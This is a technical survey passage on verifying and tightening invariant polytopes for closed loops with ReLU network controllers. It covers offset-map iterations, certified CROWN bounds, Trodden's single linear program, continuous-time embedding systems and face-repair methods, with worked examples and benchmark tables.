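If the plant is nonlinear, both its dynamics and the network need enclosures. The steered vehicle's position, for example, changes by speed times the cosine of its heading. The 2025 method, OvertPoly, breaks such an expression into functions of one variable and encloses each between two chains of line segments. Where the function curves upward, secants bound it from above and tangents from below. The method then combines these bounds over a grid of states using interval arithmetic. For products, it can use the four linear McCormick inequalities, which enclose the product of two bounded variables. In a five-step test on the vehicle, the final set had 56% less volume with these inequalities than with interval arithmetic.

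The result is a polyhedral enclosure, which consists of an upper and a lower surface made of flat pieces, with the true function between them. OvertPoly encodes the choice of piece with additional binary variables and puts the enclosures and the network into one program, so the bound accounts for both together. Each program computes an upper or lower bound on one state variable. The same constraints would work for a slanted face if cᵢ·x⁺ replaced the single variable in the objective, but the published tests cover only boxes.

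In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues replace each enclosure with one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound over a box. A CROWN-style method can then process the plant and the network as one graph. Where the bound is too loose, their algorithm CLIPPER splits either a neuron or the range of a state variable and recomputes the enclosures on each part.

The table gives their measured times in seconds for finite-horizon benchmarks. OVERTVerify is an earlier mixed-integer tool, and CORA is a toolbox that propagates curved sets through the plant and the network.

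| Benchmark | State variables | Steps | OVERTVerify | OvertPoly | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 111 | 12 | 0.5 | 60 |
| TORA | 4 | 20 | 984 | 562 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Steered vehicle | 4 | 50 | 16,348 | 3,941 | 79 | 13 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | unsupported | unsupported | 3.5 | inconclusive |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | unsupported | unsupported | inconclusive | inconclusive |

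OvertPoly's speed comes with somewhat looser sets. In the 2025 tests, its final sets were about 2% larger in volume than OVERTVerify's for cruise control, 4% for TORA and 60% for the steered vehicle. CORA failed on TORA and the steered vehicle in 2025 but verified both in the 2026 comparison, so the earlier failures are weak evidence against propagating sets.

The TORA run needs 160 bounds (two for each of four variables at each of 20 steps), so OvertPoly averages about 3.5 seconds per offset. An invariance search could well be slower per offset, because the TORA run starts from a box only 0.1 wide in each variable, whereas an invariant polytope has to contain every state the loop may visit. Over a larger set, more neurons are unstable and the plant's nonlinear functions deviate more from any linear bound.

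CLIPPER never split a neuron in these benchmarks. The controllers were small, and most of the error came from the plant. In the steered vehicle's controller, only 7 of the 500 neurons were unstable in the first pass. The plant can be enclosed more tightly by bounding each elementary function separately and composing the results. On the same vehicle, this gave a set 3.3 times smaller at step 15 but took seven times as long.

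### Continuous time

For a continuous-time loop ẋ = f(x, π(x), w), the test for face i is

cᵢ·f(x, π(x), w) ≤ 0 for every w in W and every x in P(d) with cᵢ·x = dᵢ.

The maximum is now taken over one face instead of the whole polytope. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) applies this restriction to boxes, as Harapanahalli and colleagues do, and uses the resulting bounds to build the embedding system used later for tightening.

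Restricting the computation to the face also recovers some of the precision lost by bounding u separately from x. For example, suppose ẋ = 0.2x + u + w, with the network of the one-variable loop and |w| ≤ 0.1. On the interval from −2 to 2, u ranges from −1 to 1. Using that range at the face x = 2 gives an upper bound on ẋ of 0.4 + 1 + 0.1 = 1.5, so the state seems able to move outward. But the face is the single state x = 2, where u = −1, so the correct maximum is 0.4 − 1 + 0.1 = −0.5. In higher dimensions, u varies across a face, so bounding x and u jointly still helps. A relaxation computed for the whole polytope is valid on every face, but one computed for the face alone is usually tighter.

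*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* gives an exact condition for a much larger class of sets. Let s be a continuous piecewise linear function, and consider the set where s(x) ≥ 0. On linear region j, write s(x) = aⱼ·x + bⱼ. For a loop ẋ = f(x) without disturbance, the set is invariant exactly when

aⱼ·f(x) ≥ 0 for every boundary point x in region j,

for each region that contains a piece of the boundary of dimension n − 1. The theorem assumes that s is positive throughout the interior of the set and zero exactly on its boundary, and that the set has no parts without interior, such as isolated points. An earlier exact condition also required checking intersections of regions at the boundary. For k regions meeting at a point, there can be 2ᵏ − 1 combinations, while the new condition needs at most k checks.

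A template polytope with non-empty interior fits this form. Let s(x) be the smallest of the m slacks dᵢ − cᵢ·x, so that s is non-negative exactly on P(d). In the region where face i has the smallest slack, s has coefficient vector −cᵢ, and the boundary points of P(d) in that region are the points of face i. The condition becomes cᵢ·f(x) ≤ 0 on face i, so the face-by-face test is exact when there is no disturbance. The test applies to neural loops because f only has to be locally Lipschitz, as it is for a smooth plant under a ReLU controller.

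If the plant is linear, cutting each face along the controller's linear regions leaves one linear program per part. For nonlinear dynamics, the paper uses the solver dReal, which can prove that no violation exists but may return an inconclusive answer because of its numerical tolerance. The method took 3.9 seconds for a two-dimensional system and a set defined by 32 neurons, but over eight hours for a six-dimensional system and a set defined by two layers of 12 neurons each. In those experiments, the network that describes the set creates the regions. A polytope contributes at most m regions, so for a neural loop the number of pieces to check depends mainly on the controller.

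## Tightening a polytope that is already invariant

An invariant polytope can be much larger than the loop needs. It may include unsafe states, or give only a loose idea of where the plant settles. Tightening starts from offsets d⁽⁰⁾ that pass the test g(d) ≤ d and applies the offset map repeatedly:

d⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = g(d⁽ᵏ⁾).

If the starting polytope is invariant, then because g is monotone, every later polytope is also invariant and lies inside the one before. The search can therefore stop after any update, for instance when the computing time runs out, and the last polytope is a valid answer. Finding an invariant starting polytope is a separate problem.

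The offsets also converge. The polytopes are closed, bounded and nested, and none is empty because each contains the successors of the points in the one before. They therefore share at least one point z, so offset i never falls below cᵢ·z. Since it also never rises, it converges. The limit offsets describe the intersection of all the polytopes, which is invariant because each polytope is.

If F is continuous, as it is for a ReLU network controlling a plant with continuous dynamics, the limit is a fixed point of g, because the maximum of cᵢ·F(x) over the shrinking polytopes converges to its maximum over their intersection.

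The intermediate polytopes also show how quickly the loop settles. All successors of P(d⁽ᵏ⁾) lie in P(d⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾), so a trajectory that starts in the first polytope is inside P(d⁽ᵏ⁾) after k steps.

Sometimes the first polytope contains unsafe states, and the aim is to remove them while keeping the starting states X₀ inside. The update is then d ← max(s, g(d)), entry by entry, where s holds the support values of X₀. The proof of invariance barely changes. The new offsets d′ are no larger than d, so g(d′) ≤ g(d) ≤ d′, which means the new polytope is also invariant.

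### The octagon from 2 down to its limit

For the two-variable loop, the octagon with all offsets equal to 2 is invariant, so it can serve as the starting polytope. The table shows how the offsets change when updated with the exact offset map. Opposite faces always have equal offsets, so four columns are enough.

| Updates | x₁ faces | x₂ faces | x₁ + x₂ faces | x₁ − x₂ faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
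| 0 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 1.700 | 1.928 | 1.903 | 1.903 |
| 2 | 1.622 | 1.791 | 1.621 | 1.804 |
| 3 | 1.543 | 1.397 | 1.439 | 1.574 |
| 4 | 1.359 | 1.251 | 1.376 | 1.259 |
| 5 | 1.107 | 1.201 | 1.229 | 1.143 |
| 10 | 0.765 | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.814 |
| 20 | 0.614 | 0.611 | 0.636 | 0.633 |
| 30 | 0.594 | 0.594 | 0.617 | 0.617 |
| Limit | 0.592 | 0.592 | 0.615 | 0.615 |

The first two updates still involve states where the controller is at its limit, and the offset for x₂ falls slowly. After the second update, x₁ + x₂ is at most 2.29 on the polytope. The controller reaches its limit at 2.30, so the loop is linear from here on.

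As in the linear test, each new axis offset is now 0.8 times an old diagonal offset plus a term for the disturbance, and each new diagonal offset depends on an old axis offset in the same way. At the limit, the axis offset a and the diagonal offset b satisfy

a = 0.8b + 0.1 and b = 0.8a + 0.1414,

which gives a = 0.592 and b = 0.615. The largest distance from the limit shrinks by exactly a fifth per update. It falls below 0.001 at update 34 and below one millionth at update 65. The area goes from 13.3 to 1.2.

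This run needs no mixed-integer program because the triangle relaxation over the octagon gives the exact offset on every face at every update. From the second update on, neither neuron is unstable, so neither needs to be relaxed.

For this loop, the limit is also the smallest non-empty invariant polytope of the template. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map that takes a closed, bounded, convex set into itself has a fixed point in that set. Every invariant octagon must therefore contain an equilibrium of the loop without disturbance, and the origin is the only one. The octagon must also contain every state that the disturbances can reach from the origin. The support values of those states approach 0.592 and 0.615, so no invariant octagon can have smaller offsets.

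### Several equilibria, several limits

The last argument relied on a single equilibrium. Take instead the made-up loop

x⁺ = 0.5x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1 and u = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1.

The controller returns u = x when x is between −1 and 1, −1 when x is below that range, and +1 when x is above it. Without disturbance, the loop has equilibria at −2, 0 and 2. A small deviation from 0 grows by half at every step, and the state settles near −2 or 2. Since F is increasing, the two ends of an interval update independently.

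| Invariant start | Limit of tightening |
|---|---|
| −3 to 3 | −2.2 to 2.2 |
| 0.2 to 3 | 0.2 to 2.2 |
| 0.3 to 3 | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| −3 to −0.3 | −2.2 to −1.8 |

All four limits are fixed points of g. The loop eventually stays in one of two intervals of width 0.4, but the first limit is 4.4 wide because a single interval that contains both must also contain the gap between them. The second and third starting intervals differ by 0.1 at one end, and their limits differ in width by a factor of five.

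In general, tightening finds the largest fixed point at or below its start. If e is a fixed point with e ≤ d⁽⁰⁾, then applying g k times gives e ≤ d⁽ᵏ⁾, so the iteration never gets below e. When g has several fixed points, the limit can be much larger than the smallest invariant polytope around the starting states. An unsafe state in the limit therefore doesn't, on its own, show that the template has failed.

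One can instead start with the offsets d equal to s, the support values of the starting states X₀, and repeatedly apply d ← max(s, g(d)). The offsets then rise towards those of the smallest invariant polytope that contains X₀, if one exists. But the intermediate polytopes are generally not invariant, so stopping early does not guarantee an invariant polytope.

### Updating with certified bounds

With a certified offset bound ĝ(d) in place of g(d), the safe update is

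d ← min(d, ĝ(d)), entry by entry.

Let d′ be the new offsets. Because P(d) is invariant, g(d) ≤ d, and because the bound is valid, g(d) ≤ ĝ(d). Together these give g(d) ≤ d′. Since d′ ≤ d and the exact map g is always monotone, g(d′) ≤ g(d) ≤ d′, so P(d′) is invariant. The proof does not require ĝ to be monotone.

By the same argument, a program can lower one face at a time and leave a face where it is when the verifier times out. A bound computed for a larger polytope remains valid on every smaller one, so the update can keep using it by taking the minimum.

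Without the minimum, the update can lose invariance, because CROWN may return a looser bound on a smaller input set. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) shows this with one ReLU neuron. CROWN picks the slope of the neuron's lower line by comparing the two ends of the input range. For inputs from −3 to 2 it picks a ≥ 0, so the lower bound is 0. For inputs from −1 to 2 it picks a ≥ x, so the lower bound drops to −1. Interval arithmetic doesn't return looser bounds on smaller input sets.

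As an example, that neuron can be placed in the loop x⁺ = 1.2 − 1.1·ReLU(x), which has no disturbance. From the starting interval [−3, 2], CROWN encloses the successors in [−1, 1.2], so the starting interval is invariant. On [−1, 1.2], CROWN switches to the lower bound a ≥ x and encloses the successors in [−0.12, 2.3]. A program that adopted each new enclosure would now hold [−0.12, 2.3], which is not invariant because the state 2.3 moves to −1.33. Taking the minimum of the old and new upper ends keeps the upper end at 1.2, and the resulting interval [−0.12, 1.2] is invariant.

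CROWN fails to verify this last interval as a new candidate because its upper bound is 1.33. The proof of invariance is the whole chain of updates from a start that did pass. A program should therefore save the start and the bounds so that others can check its result, since the same verifier may be unable to confirm the final offsets.

Some convergence results still hold with certified bounds: the offsets never rise, they converge, and the limit polytope is invariant. The result on how long the offsets take to settle also holds, because d′ ≥ g(d).

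However, the limit need not be a fixed point of g, so it may be larger than the limit of the exact iteration from the same start. A smaller start no longer guarantees a smaller limit. Two runs from the same start can end in different polytopes if they process the faces in different orders or use different solver settings. If the offsets stop shrinking, either the loop or the verifier may be the cause.

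Splitting the input set reduces at least the last of these problems. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems* proves that CROWN's bounds lie inside those of a cruder, monotone method whose error is at most proportional to the size of the input box. Cutting a box into M parts along every variable therefore reduces the error at least in proportion to 1/M, but the total number of parts grows exponentially with the number of variables.

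### One linear program for linear loops

For a linear loop x⁺ = Ax + w, Trodden replaces the whole iteration with a single linear program. As in Trodden's uniqueness result, A is stable and W = {w : Ew ≤ e} contains the origin in its interior. For each face i, the program has two unknown numbers yᵢ and zᵢ, an unknown state ξᵢ and an unknown disturbance ωᵢ. It maximizes the sum of all yᵢ and zᵢ subject to

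yᵢ ≤ cᵢ·Aξᵢ, Cξᵢ ≤ y + z, zᵢ ≤ cᵢ·ωᵢ and Eωᵢ ≤ e, for every i.

The offsets are d = y + z. For each face i, the constraints require some state in P(d) and some disturbance in W to have a successor at least as far out as dᵢ in that face's direction. This means d ≤ g(d), which is the invariance condition with the inequality reversed.

Maximizing d subject to d ≤ g(d) gives the smallest invariant polytope because the largest such d is a fixed point of g, and under these assumptions g has only one. The more obvious formulation, minimizing the offsets subject to g(d) ≤ d, is not a linear program because every constraint contains a maximum over a polytope that depends on the unknown d.

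Setting every unknown to zero satisfies all the constraints, so the program is always feasible. Trodden proves that it has a finite optimum exactly when the template admits an invariant polytope with the origin in its interior, and that otherwise the objective is unbounded. The box template is an unbounded case on the linear part of the two-variable loop. If both half-widths are h, the new ones are 1.131h + 0.1. This exceeds h for every h, so d ≤ g(d) always holds and h can grow without bound.

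Trodden tested the program with two linear controllers on a plant with two state variables, and compared it with an earlier paper's iteration, which starts from zero offsets. The iteration stopped when no offset changed by more than one millionth.

| Faces | Updates | Linear programs solved | Time for the iteration | Time for the single program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 34 | 238 | 1.7 s | 0.005 s |
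| 172 | 70 | over 12,000 | 90 s | 0.30 s |

The two rows use different controllers, and Trodden notes that optimized code would shorten the iteration's times. Still, a factor of 300 is unlikely to come from the code alone. Because the single program is fast, Trodden suggests solving it again whenever the disturbance set changes. In one test with 48 faces and a larger, off-centre disturbance set, solving it again took 0.03 seconds.

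None of these tests includes a neural network, but one can also use the program near an equilibrium in the interior of one of the network's linear pieces, where the loop is linear up to a shift of the origin. This means solving the program for that piece and then checking that the resulting polytope lies inside the piece. For the octagon, this gives 0.592 and 0.615 at once, and the polytope is valid for the neural loop because x₁ + x₂ reaches only 0.87 on it. If the program is unbounded, this rules out only invariant polytopes that fit inside the piece.

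### When the matrix can vary

Raković and Trodden consider linear loops whose matrix can change at every step within the convex hull of q known matrices. They assume that the loop is stable under every possible sequence of these matrices. The offset map then takes the largest value over all q matrices, and the constraint on yᵢ becomes

yᵢ ≤ the largest of cᵢ·A₁ξᵢ, …, cᵢ·A_qξᵢ.

The condition requires yᵢ to be below at least one of the q values. A linear program cannot express this kind of choice, so the exact formulation needs zero-or-one variables. Raković and Trodden recommend the iteration instead.

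The iteration provably converges to a unique fixed point from both below and above. The offsets rise if it starts from the support values of the disturbance set, and fall if it starts from an invariant polytope or any enlarged copy of one. From any start between these two, the offsets stay between a rising and a falling sequence, so they converge to the same point, though they may go up and down on the way.

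Their experiments have two state variables and use regular polygons as templates, again with a tolerance of one millionth.

| Matrices | Faces | Updates | Linear programs per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 41 | 16 |
| 2 | 50 | 47 | 100 |
| 4 | 8 | 43 | 32 |
| 4 | 50 | 43 | 200 |
| 8 | 8 | 95 | 64 |
| 8 | 50 | 99 | 400 |

The number of updates hardly depends on the number of faces. The runs with eight matrices took about twice as many updates as the others, and they were the only runs whose starting polytopes were not invariant. Each update solves one linear program for each pair of face and matrix, so the largest run solved about 39,600 linear programs.

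The mixed-integer version took 0.1 seconds with two matrices and 8 faces, 20 seconds with eight matrices and 8 faces, and 18.5 hours with two matrices and 50 faces. Finding all the offsets at once could also be slow for neural loops, because it would need zero-or-one variables for the neurons. The iteration solves one face at a time, so each of its mixed-integer programs covers one copy of the network rather than one per face.

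### Networks without biases

Part of the linear theory carries over to networks that are continuous and positively homogeneous, meaning that π(αx) = απ(x) for every α ≥ 0. Trodden restates a 2013 existence theorem by Raković, Kouvaritakis and Cannon for a linear plant with such a controller. If the template admits an invariant polytope around the origin, then g has a fixed point, and the iteration from zero offsets converges to the fixed point with the smallest sum of offsets.

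A ReLU network without biases is positively homogeneous. Multiplying its input by α > 0 multiplies every neuron's value by α, because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z). The theorem therefore applies to such a network when it controls a linear plant.

Trodden's proof that the fixed point is unique also works for these networks, although Trodden states it only for linear loops. Let ψ hold the support values of the disturbance set, which are all positive. Suppose that d and e are two fixed points with positive offsets and that e is larger than d in some entry. Shrink e by the largest factor α for which αe ≤ d. Then α is below 1, and αe equals d in at least one entry i. Shrinking the polytope scales the part of g that comes from the state but leaves ψ alone, so

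g(αe) = α(e − ψ) + ψ = αe + (1 − α)ψ.

So gᵢ(αe) > dᵢ. But αe ≤ d and g is monotone, so gᵢ(αe) ≤ gᵢ(d) = dᵢ, which is a contradiction. There is therefore only one such fixed point, and tightening reaches it from any invariant polytope that contains the origin.

If the network has no biases, enlarging an invariant polytope around the origin keeps it invariant, because the disturbance becomes smaller relative to the polytope. This makes these networks easy to analyse, but such a controller cannot level off at a fixed maximum input, since doubling the state doubles its output.

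The saturating controllers in the examples need their biases of +1 and −1 for this reason. With those biases, g can have several fixed points again. In the one-variable loop of the earlier sections, tightening that starts at 4.5 stays there, while tightening that starts at 4.4 falls to 0.125.

### Tightening in continuous time

Because a continuous-time loop has no next state to enclose, Harapanahalli and colleagues let the box move according to a differential equation, which they call the embedding system. Its state consists of the n lower ends and n upper ends of the box. The upper end of coordinate i moves at an upper bound on ẋᵢ, computed over the face where xᵢ is at its upper end. The lower end moves at a lower bound on ẋᵢ, computed over the opposite face.

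The face-by-face invariance test then becomes a check of signs at one point of this 2n-dimensional system, where no upper end may move up and no lower end may move down.

In the continuous-time loop ẋ = 0.2x + u + w used earlier, the upper end of the interval from −d to d moves at

0.1 − 0.8d if d ≤ 1, and 0.2d − 0.9 if d > 1.

This is negative for d between 0.125 and 4.5, so every interval with d in that range is invariant. Starting from d = 2, the embedding system shrinks the interval towards d = 0.125. Running the system backwards in time makes the interval grow. It reaches d = 4.16 after 10 time units and approaches 4.5 without reaching it.

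Harapanahalli and colleagues prove in general that if a box passes the sign test and the bounds are monotone, running the embedding system forward from that box produces nested invariant boxes that converge to a limit box. Every trajectory that starts in the first box also converges to the limit box. Running the system backwards gives larger invariant boxes as long as the sign test passes and the box stays inside the region where the bounds are valid. This partly makes up for starting with a small box.

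For parallelotopes, they apply the same method in the coordinates y = Tx. They bound the plant's derivatives in the original coordinates and then transform the bounds. Rewriting the dynamics in the new coordinates first often produces complicated expressions with loose interval bounds, although it would be simpler to describe.

Their one example has eight state variables, which are the positions and velocities of two vehicles in the plane. A ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons steers the leader, and a conventional controller makes the second vehicle follow it. The network learned from 5.7 million samples from an optimizing controller that drives the leader to the origin around four circular obstacles. The matrix T came from the eigenvectors of the loop linearized at its equilibrium.

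Verifying the first parallelotope took 0.38 seconds. Running the embedding system forward and backward gave a family of 93 nested parallelotopes in 40.28 seconds, or about 0.43 seconds each. The first one is small. It keeps the leader within 0.06 of its equilibrium position, and the nearest obstacle is about 3.4 away. It shows that the two vehicles stay near equilibrium once they are there, but it has no bearing on how the leader gets around the obstacles.

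The assumption of monotone bounds holds if one computes CROWN's linear bounds on the network once, over a fixed region, and reuses them. In the experiment, however, the program recomputed the bounds as the box changed. It used a version of CROWN that gives a neuron's upper and lower lines the same slope, and this version isn't monotone either once other terms are added to the neuron's output. For ReLU(x) − 0.4x, shrinking the interval from [−3, 2] to [−1, 2] loosens the lower bound from 0 to −0.27.

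The sign test itself doesn't require monotone bounds, so testing each of the 93 sets separately is enough to prove them invariant. These separate tests also account for the small errors from solving the differential equation in steps of 0.1 forward and 0.05 backward.

For templates with more faces than a parallelotope, Harapanahalli and Coogan apply the sign test to their rewritten loop, which has one coordinate per face direction. The polytope becomes a box in these coordinates, but the coordinates depend on each other, so most points of the box correspond to no state. Their method uses these dependencies to shrink the box before bounding the motion on a face. For example, on the top right face of the octagon with all offsets 2, x₁ + x₂ is 2.83 and neither x₁ nor x₂ exceeds 2, so both must be at least 0.83. The bound then has to cover a square of side 1.17 instead of side 4.

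## Shrinking a candidate that is not yet invariant

Tightening works because its starting polytope passes the test g(d) ≤ d and monotonicity preserves that inequality for every later polytope. A candidate that fails the test has no such inequality to preserve, so its offsets must be changed until every face passes. Lowering dᵢ removes states from the polytope, which can only help the other faces, but it also lowers the upper limit on gᵢ(d). If gᵢ(d) falls by less than dᵢ does, the margin dᵢ − gᵢ(d) for face i shrinks.

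### Cutting faces back to the successors

The update d ← min(d, g(d)) is safe for tightening, but it can fail to repair a candidate that is not yet invariant. For example, under the loop x⁺ = 2x, the successors of the interval from −1 to 1 fill the interval from −2 to 2. The smaller of 1 and 2 is 1, so the update leaves the original interval unchanged, even though every state in it beyond ±0.5 leaves in one step.

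The test fails because some states in the polytope have successors outside it. Instead of removing those states, the update removes the parts of the polytope that lie beyond all successors.

Discarding those parts sometimes also removes the states that make the candidate fail. In the two-variable loop, the octagon with all offsets 2.5 is not invariant, because the exact new offsets are 2.64 for the x₂ faces and 2.52 for the slanted ones, both above 2.5. Only the x₁ offsets can be lowered at first, but lowering them makes it possible to lower the others.

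| Updates | x₁ faces | x₂ faces | x₁ + x₂ faces | x₁ − x₂ faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 2.10 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 2.10 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 2.21 | 2.07 | 2.39 |

The octagon in the last row is invariant. If all offsets start at 8 instead, the first update lowers the x₁ faces to 6.5 and the search then stalls, because g gives 10.4, 8.1 and 9.3 for the other three pairs. The invariant octagon with offsets 2 lies well inside this candidate, so a stall doesn't show that the candidate contains no invariant polytope.

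### Removing the states that leave

One can instead remove exactly the states that may leave:

S ← {x in S : F(x) + w is in S for every w in W}.

Repeating this backward cut gives a nested sequence of sets whose intersection is the largest invariant set inside the candidate. The intermediate sets are generally not invariant, as Fiacchini and Alamir (2017) point out for linear plants in *Computing control invariant sets is easy*, so stopping early does not guarantee an invariant set. For x⁺ = 2x, each pass halves the interval, and only the limit, the single state 0, is invariant.

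The remainder may also need faces that the template lacks. In the octagon with offsets 2.5, the states with |x₁ + x₂| above 3.4 can leave through the x₂ faces. Removing them lowers the x₁ + x₂ offsets to 2.40. On the second pass, some states near two corners fail the new limit, and removing them adds the inequality

|1.57x₁ + 0.43x₂| ≤ 4.2.

The resulting polygon is invariant, so the backward cut stops there. However, the polygon has ten sides, two of which face directions outside the octagon template.

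Returning to the template requires choosing an octagon inside this ten-sided set. Lowering the offsets of the x₁ faces from 2.5 to 2.40 removes the excess corners, and so does lowering those of the x₁ + x₂ faces from 2.40 to 2.23. Neither octagon contains the other. The first is invariant, but the second is not, because its successors reach 2.40 in the x₁ + x₂ direction, beyond the new offset of 2.23.

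Enclosing a set from outside requires no such choice, because the support values give a unique smallest polytope. Program analysts face the same asymmetry when they look for conditions that guarantee a program's correctness. Miné's *Inferring Sufficient Conditions with Backward Polyhedral Under-Approximations* works backwards with single polyhedra that lie inside the exact set. Its "lower widening" discards extra states so that the shrinking ends after finitely many steps. Ascari, Bruni and Gori note that this approach gives up having a best approximation.

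A system can have an invariant polytope but no invariant box, however small. The software notebook *Discrete-time Switched Invariant Set* applies the backward cut to a square with corners at (±1, ±1), for a linear system that may switch between two matrices. One pass adds the inequality |x₁ + x₂| ≤ 4/3, and the resulting hexagon is invariant. A centred box with half-widths a and b would need a ≤ b for one matrix and 3b ≤ a for the other, so no box larger than the single point at the origin is invariant.

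With a neural network in the loop, removing the states that leave the candidate in one step can split it into separate pieces. For example, let the plant be x⁺ = u with u = 1.5 − 3·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(−x), and start from the interval from −1 to 1. The states that stay have |x| between 1/6 and 5/6, so they form two separate intervals. After k passes of removal, 2ᵏ intervals remain, and their widths shrink towards zero as k grows.

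Some methods for neural systems accept this and store the remainder as a union of boxes. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility*, divide the state space into a grid of small boxes and repeatedly discard any box from which they cannot show that the state can return to the remaining set. The grid is finite, so the process must end, though possibly with no boxes left. Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, sort boxes into those inside the largest controlled invariant set, those outside it and those still undecided. They use linear bounds on the network because, in their view, the mixed-integer programs of the 2025 method limit it to smaller networks.

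In both papers, the network models the plant, and the goal is to find sets in which a freely chosen input can keep the state. In a loop with a fixed controller, there is no input to choose. Together, the boxes can describe shapes that a single polytope cannot, but a grid with N divisions per variable has Nⁿ boxes for n variables.

### Scaling a fixed shape

Uniform scaling keeps the proportions of the offsets and changes only their common size. It reduces the search to one number. For octagons with all offsets equal to r, the exact offset map of the two-variable loop is

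| Faces | New offset for r ≤ 1.63 | New offset for r > 1.63 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.8r + 0.1 | 0.8r + 0.1 |
| x₂ | 0.8r + 0.1 | 1.414r − 0.9 |
| Slanted | 0.8r + 0.141 | 1.234r − 0.566 |

The formulas change at 1.63 because larger octagons include states where the controller is at its limit.

The lower limit of 0.71 found earlier comes from the slanted faces, which require 0.8r + 0.141 ≤ r. It is due entirely to the disturbance.

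For large octagons, the x₂ faces fail first. Their condition, 1.414r − 0.9 ≤ r, holds only for r ≤ 2.17. Above that size, the saturated input of −1 can no longer offset the growth of x₁ + x₂. The slanted faces would allow r up to 2.41.

The octagon is therefore invariant exactly when r is between about 0.71 and 2.17. A stronger disturbance narrows this range from both ends. If w₁ and w₂ can exceed about 0.23 in size, no octagon with equal offsets is invariant.

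An error in the controller has a similar effect on the lower limit. *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026) studies a ReLU network that imitates a controller that repeatedly solves an optimization problem, and proves that the loop converges to an invariant set whose size is at most proportional to the imitation error. An earlier analysis gave a bound that scales with the square root of the error, which is much larger when the error is small.

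A program can find a working scale by halving r until the test passes. Halving 2.5 once gives 1.25, which passes. Seven bisection steps between 1.25 and 2.5 then locate the upper limit to within 0.01. A network with more pieces can have several working ranges, and bisection finds the end of only one.

Monotonicity lets an upward search skip some scales. If the test fails at r because some face requires r′, every scale from r up to r′ also fails. For instance, at r = 0.3 the slanted faces require 0.38, so the search can skip 0.35. A failure at r does not determine whether smaller scales pass.

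Scaling cannot make a candidate invariant if the loop is linear and has no disturbance. Multiplying all offsets by r > 0 also multiplies every entry of g by r, so a face that fails at one size fails at every size, as in the loop x⁺ = 2x. The same holds for a linear plant controlled by a network without biases.

If such a loop has a disturbance, enlarging the polytope can help, but shrinking it never does. Shrinking works for the saturating controller because the smaller octagon leaves out states where the control is too weak. Fiacchini and Alamir use scaling for a different purpose. They first find an invariant set without considering the limits on the state, then shrink it until it fits within those limits.

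### Moving each face according to its sensitivity

Scaling cannot raise one face while lowering another. *Iterative Computation of Polyhedral Invariants Sets for Polynomial Dynamical Systems* (Ben Sassi, Girard and Sankaranarayanan, 2014) presents a repair method that can. It extends an earlier method with fixed face directions from *Computation of Polytopic Invariants for Polynomial Dynamical Systems using Linear Programming* (Ben Sassi and Girard, 2010). Both methods apply to a continuous-time system ẋ = f(x), where f is a polynomial, with no disturbance or neural network.

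Each iteration starts with the face-by-face test for continuous time. The margin of face k is the smallest value of −cₖ·f(x) on that face, and the polytope is invariant if all margins are positive.

Computing a margin exactly requires minimizing a polynomial over a face, so the method computes a lower bound instead. It works inside a rectangle R that contains the polytope and rewrites the polynomial with several copies of each variable. For example, x² becomes the product of two copies. The rewritten function, called the blossom, is affine in each copy separately, so its smallest value over a box is at a corner. Because the copies of a variable are interchangeable, a variable of degree δ needs only δ + 1 combinations of corner values instead of 2ᵟ.

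The test for face k is then a linear program. It maximizes t subject to

t ≤ pₖ(v) + Σᵢ λₖᵢ(cᵢ·v − dᵢ) for every corner v, with λₖᵢ ≥ 0 for i ≠ k.

Here pₖ is the blossom of −cₖ·f, and cᵢ·v uses the average of each variable's copies. On face k, the added term for that face is zero and the others are at most zero, so the right-hand side never exceeds the true value there. The optimum tₖ is therefore a lower bound on the margin.

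The multipliers λₖᵢ also show how the bound reacts when faces move. Suppose each offset dᵢ changes by αᵢ. The old multipliers are still allowed in the new program, and with them the bound is

tₖ − Σᵢ λₖᵢαᵢ.

The new optimum is at least this large. The minus sign for i ≠ k makes sense geometrically, because raising another face can only lengthen face k and add states to it.

A second linear program chooses the changes. It maximizes the smallest of these predicted bounds over all faces, subject to |αᵢ| ≤ ε and to limits that keep the polytope non-empty and inside R. The user picks the step size ε.

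If the directions are fixed and the optimum is non-negative, the new polytope is invariant without further testing, since each predicted margin is a lower bound on the true one. If the optimum is negative, the polytope may still be invariant because the true margins can be larger than predicted. The method therefore solves the face programs again for the new polytope and, if any face fails, repeats the process from that polytope.

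### Turning the faces as well

The 2014 version also lets each direction cᵢ change by a small vector uᵢ. The predicted bound for face k then includes the term Σᵢ λₖᵢ(uᵢ·v), which depends on the corner v. The paper's theorem gives a separate bound for each corner, but only the smallest of these bounds is valid. The linear program handles this correctly by including a constraint for every corner.

When face k turns, the function to minimize changes from −cₖ·f to −(cₖ + uₖ)·f. The published prediction also leaves out this change, so a positive optimum doesn't prove invariance once the directions have moved, and the re-check becomes essential. The missing term is linear in uₖ, so one could add it to the program.

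Turning the faces also makes the second program larger. With 18 faces and three state variables, it has 73 unknowns instead of 19.

The published examples are small, and each computation took seconds. The FitzHugh–Nagumo model uses two state variables to describe the electrical activity of a neuron, and it settles into a repeating cycle. With eight fixed directions, the 2010 method found an invariant octagon around the cycle in 15 iterations. Each iteration solved eight programs with 9 variables and 15 inequalities, and one more to choose the changes. In the 2014 paper, both versions ran for 8 iterations on this model, and the version that turns the faces found the larger invariant polytope.

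For a phytoplankton growth model with three state variables and a polytope with 18 faces, the number of iterations fell from 11 to 6 when the faces could turn. These are single runs from chosen starting polytopes, so they are weak evidence of how often turning helps.

### How the repair fails

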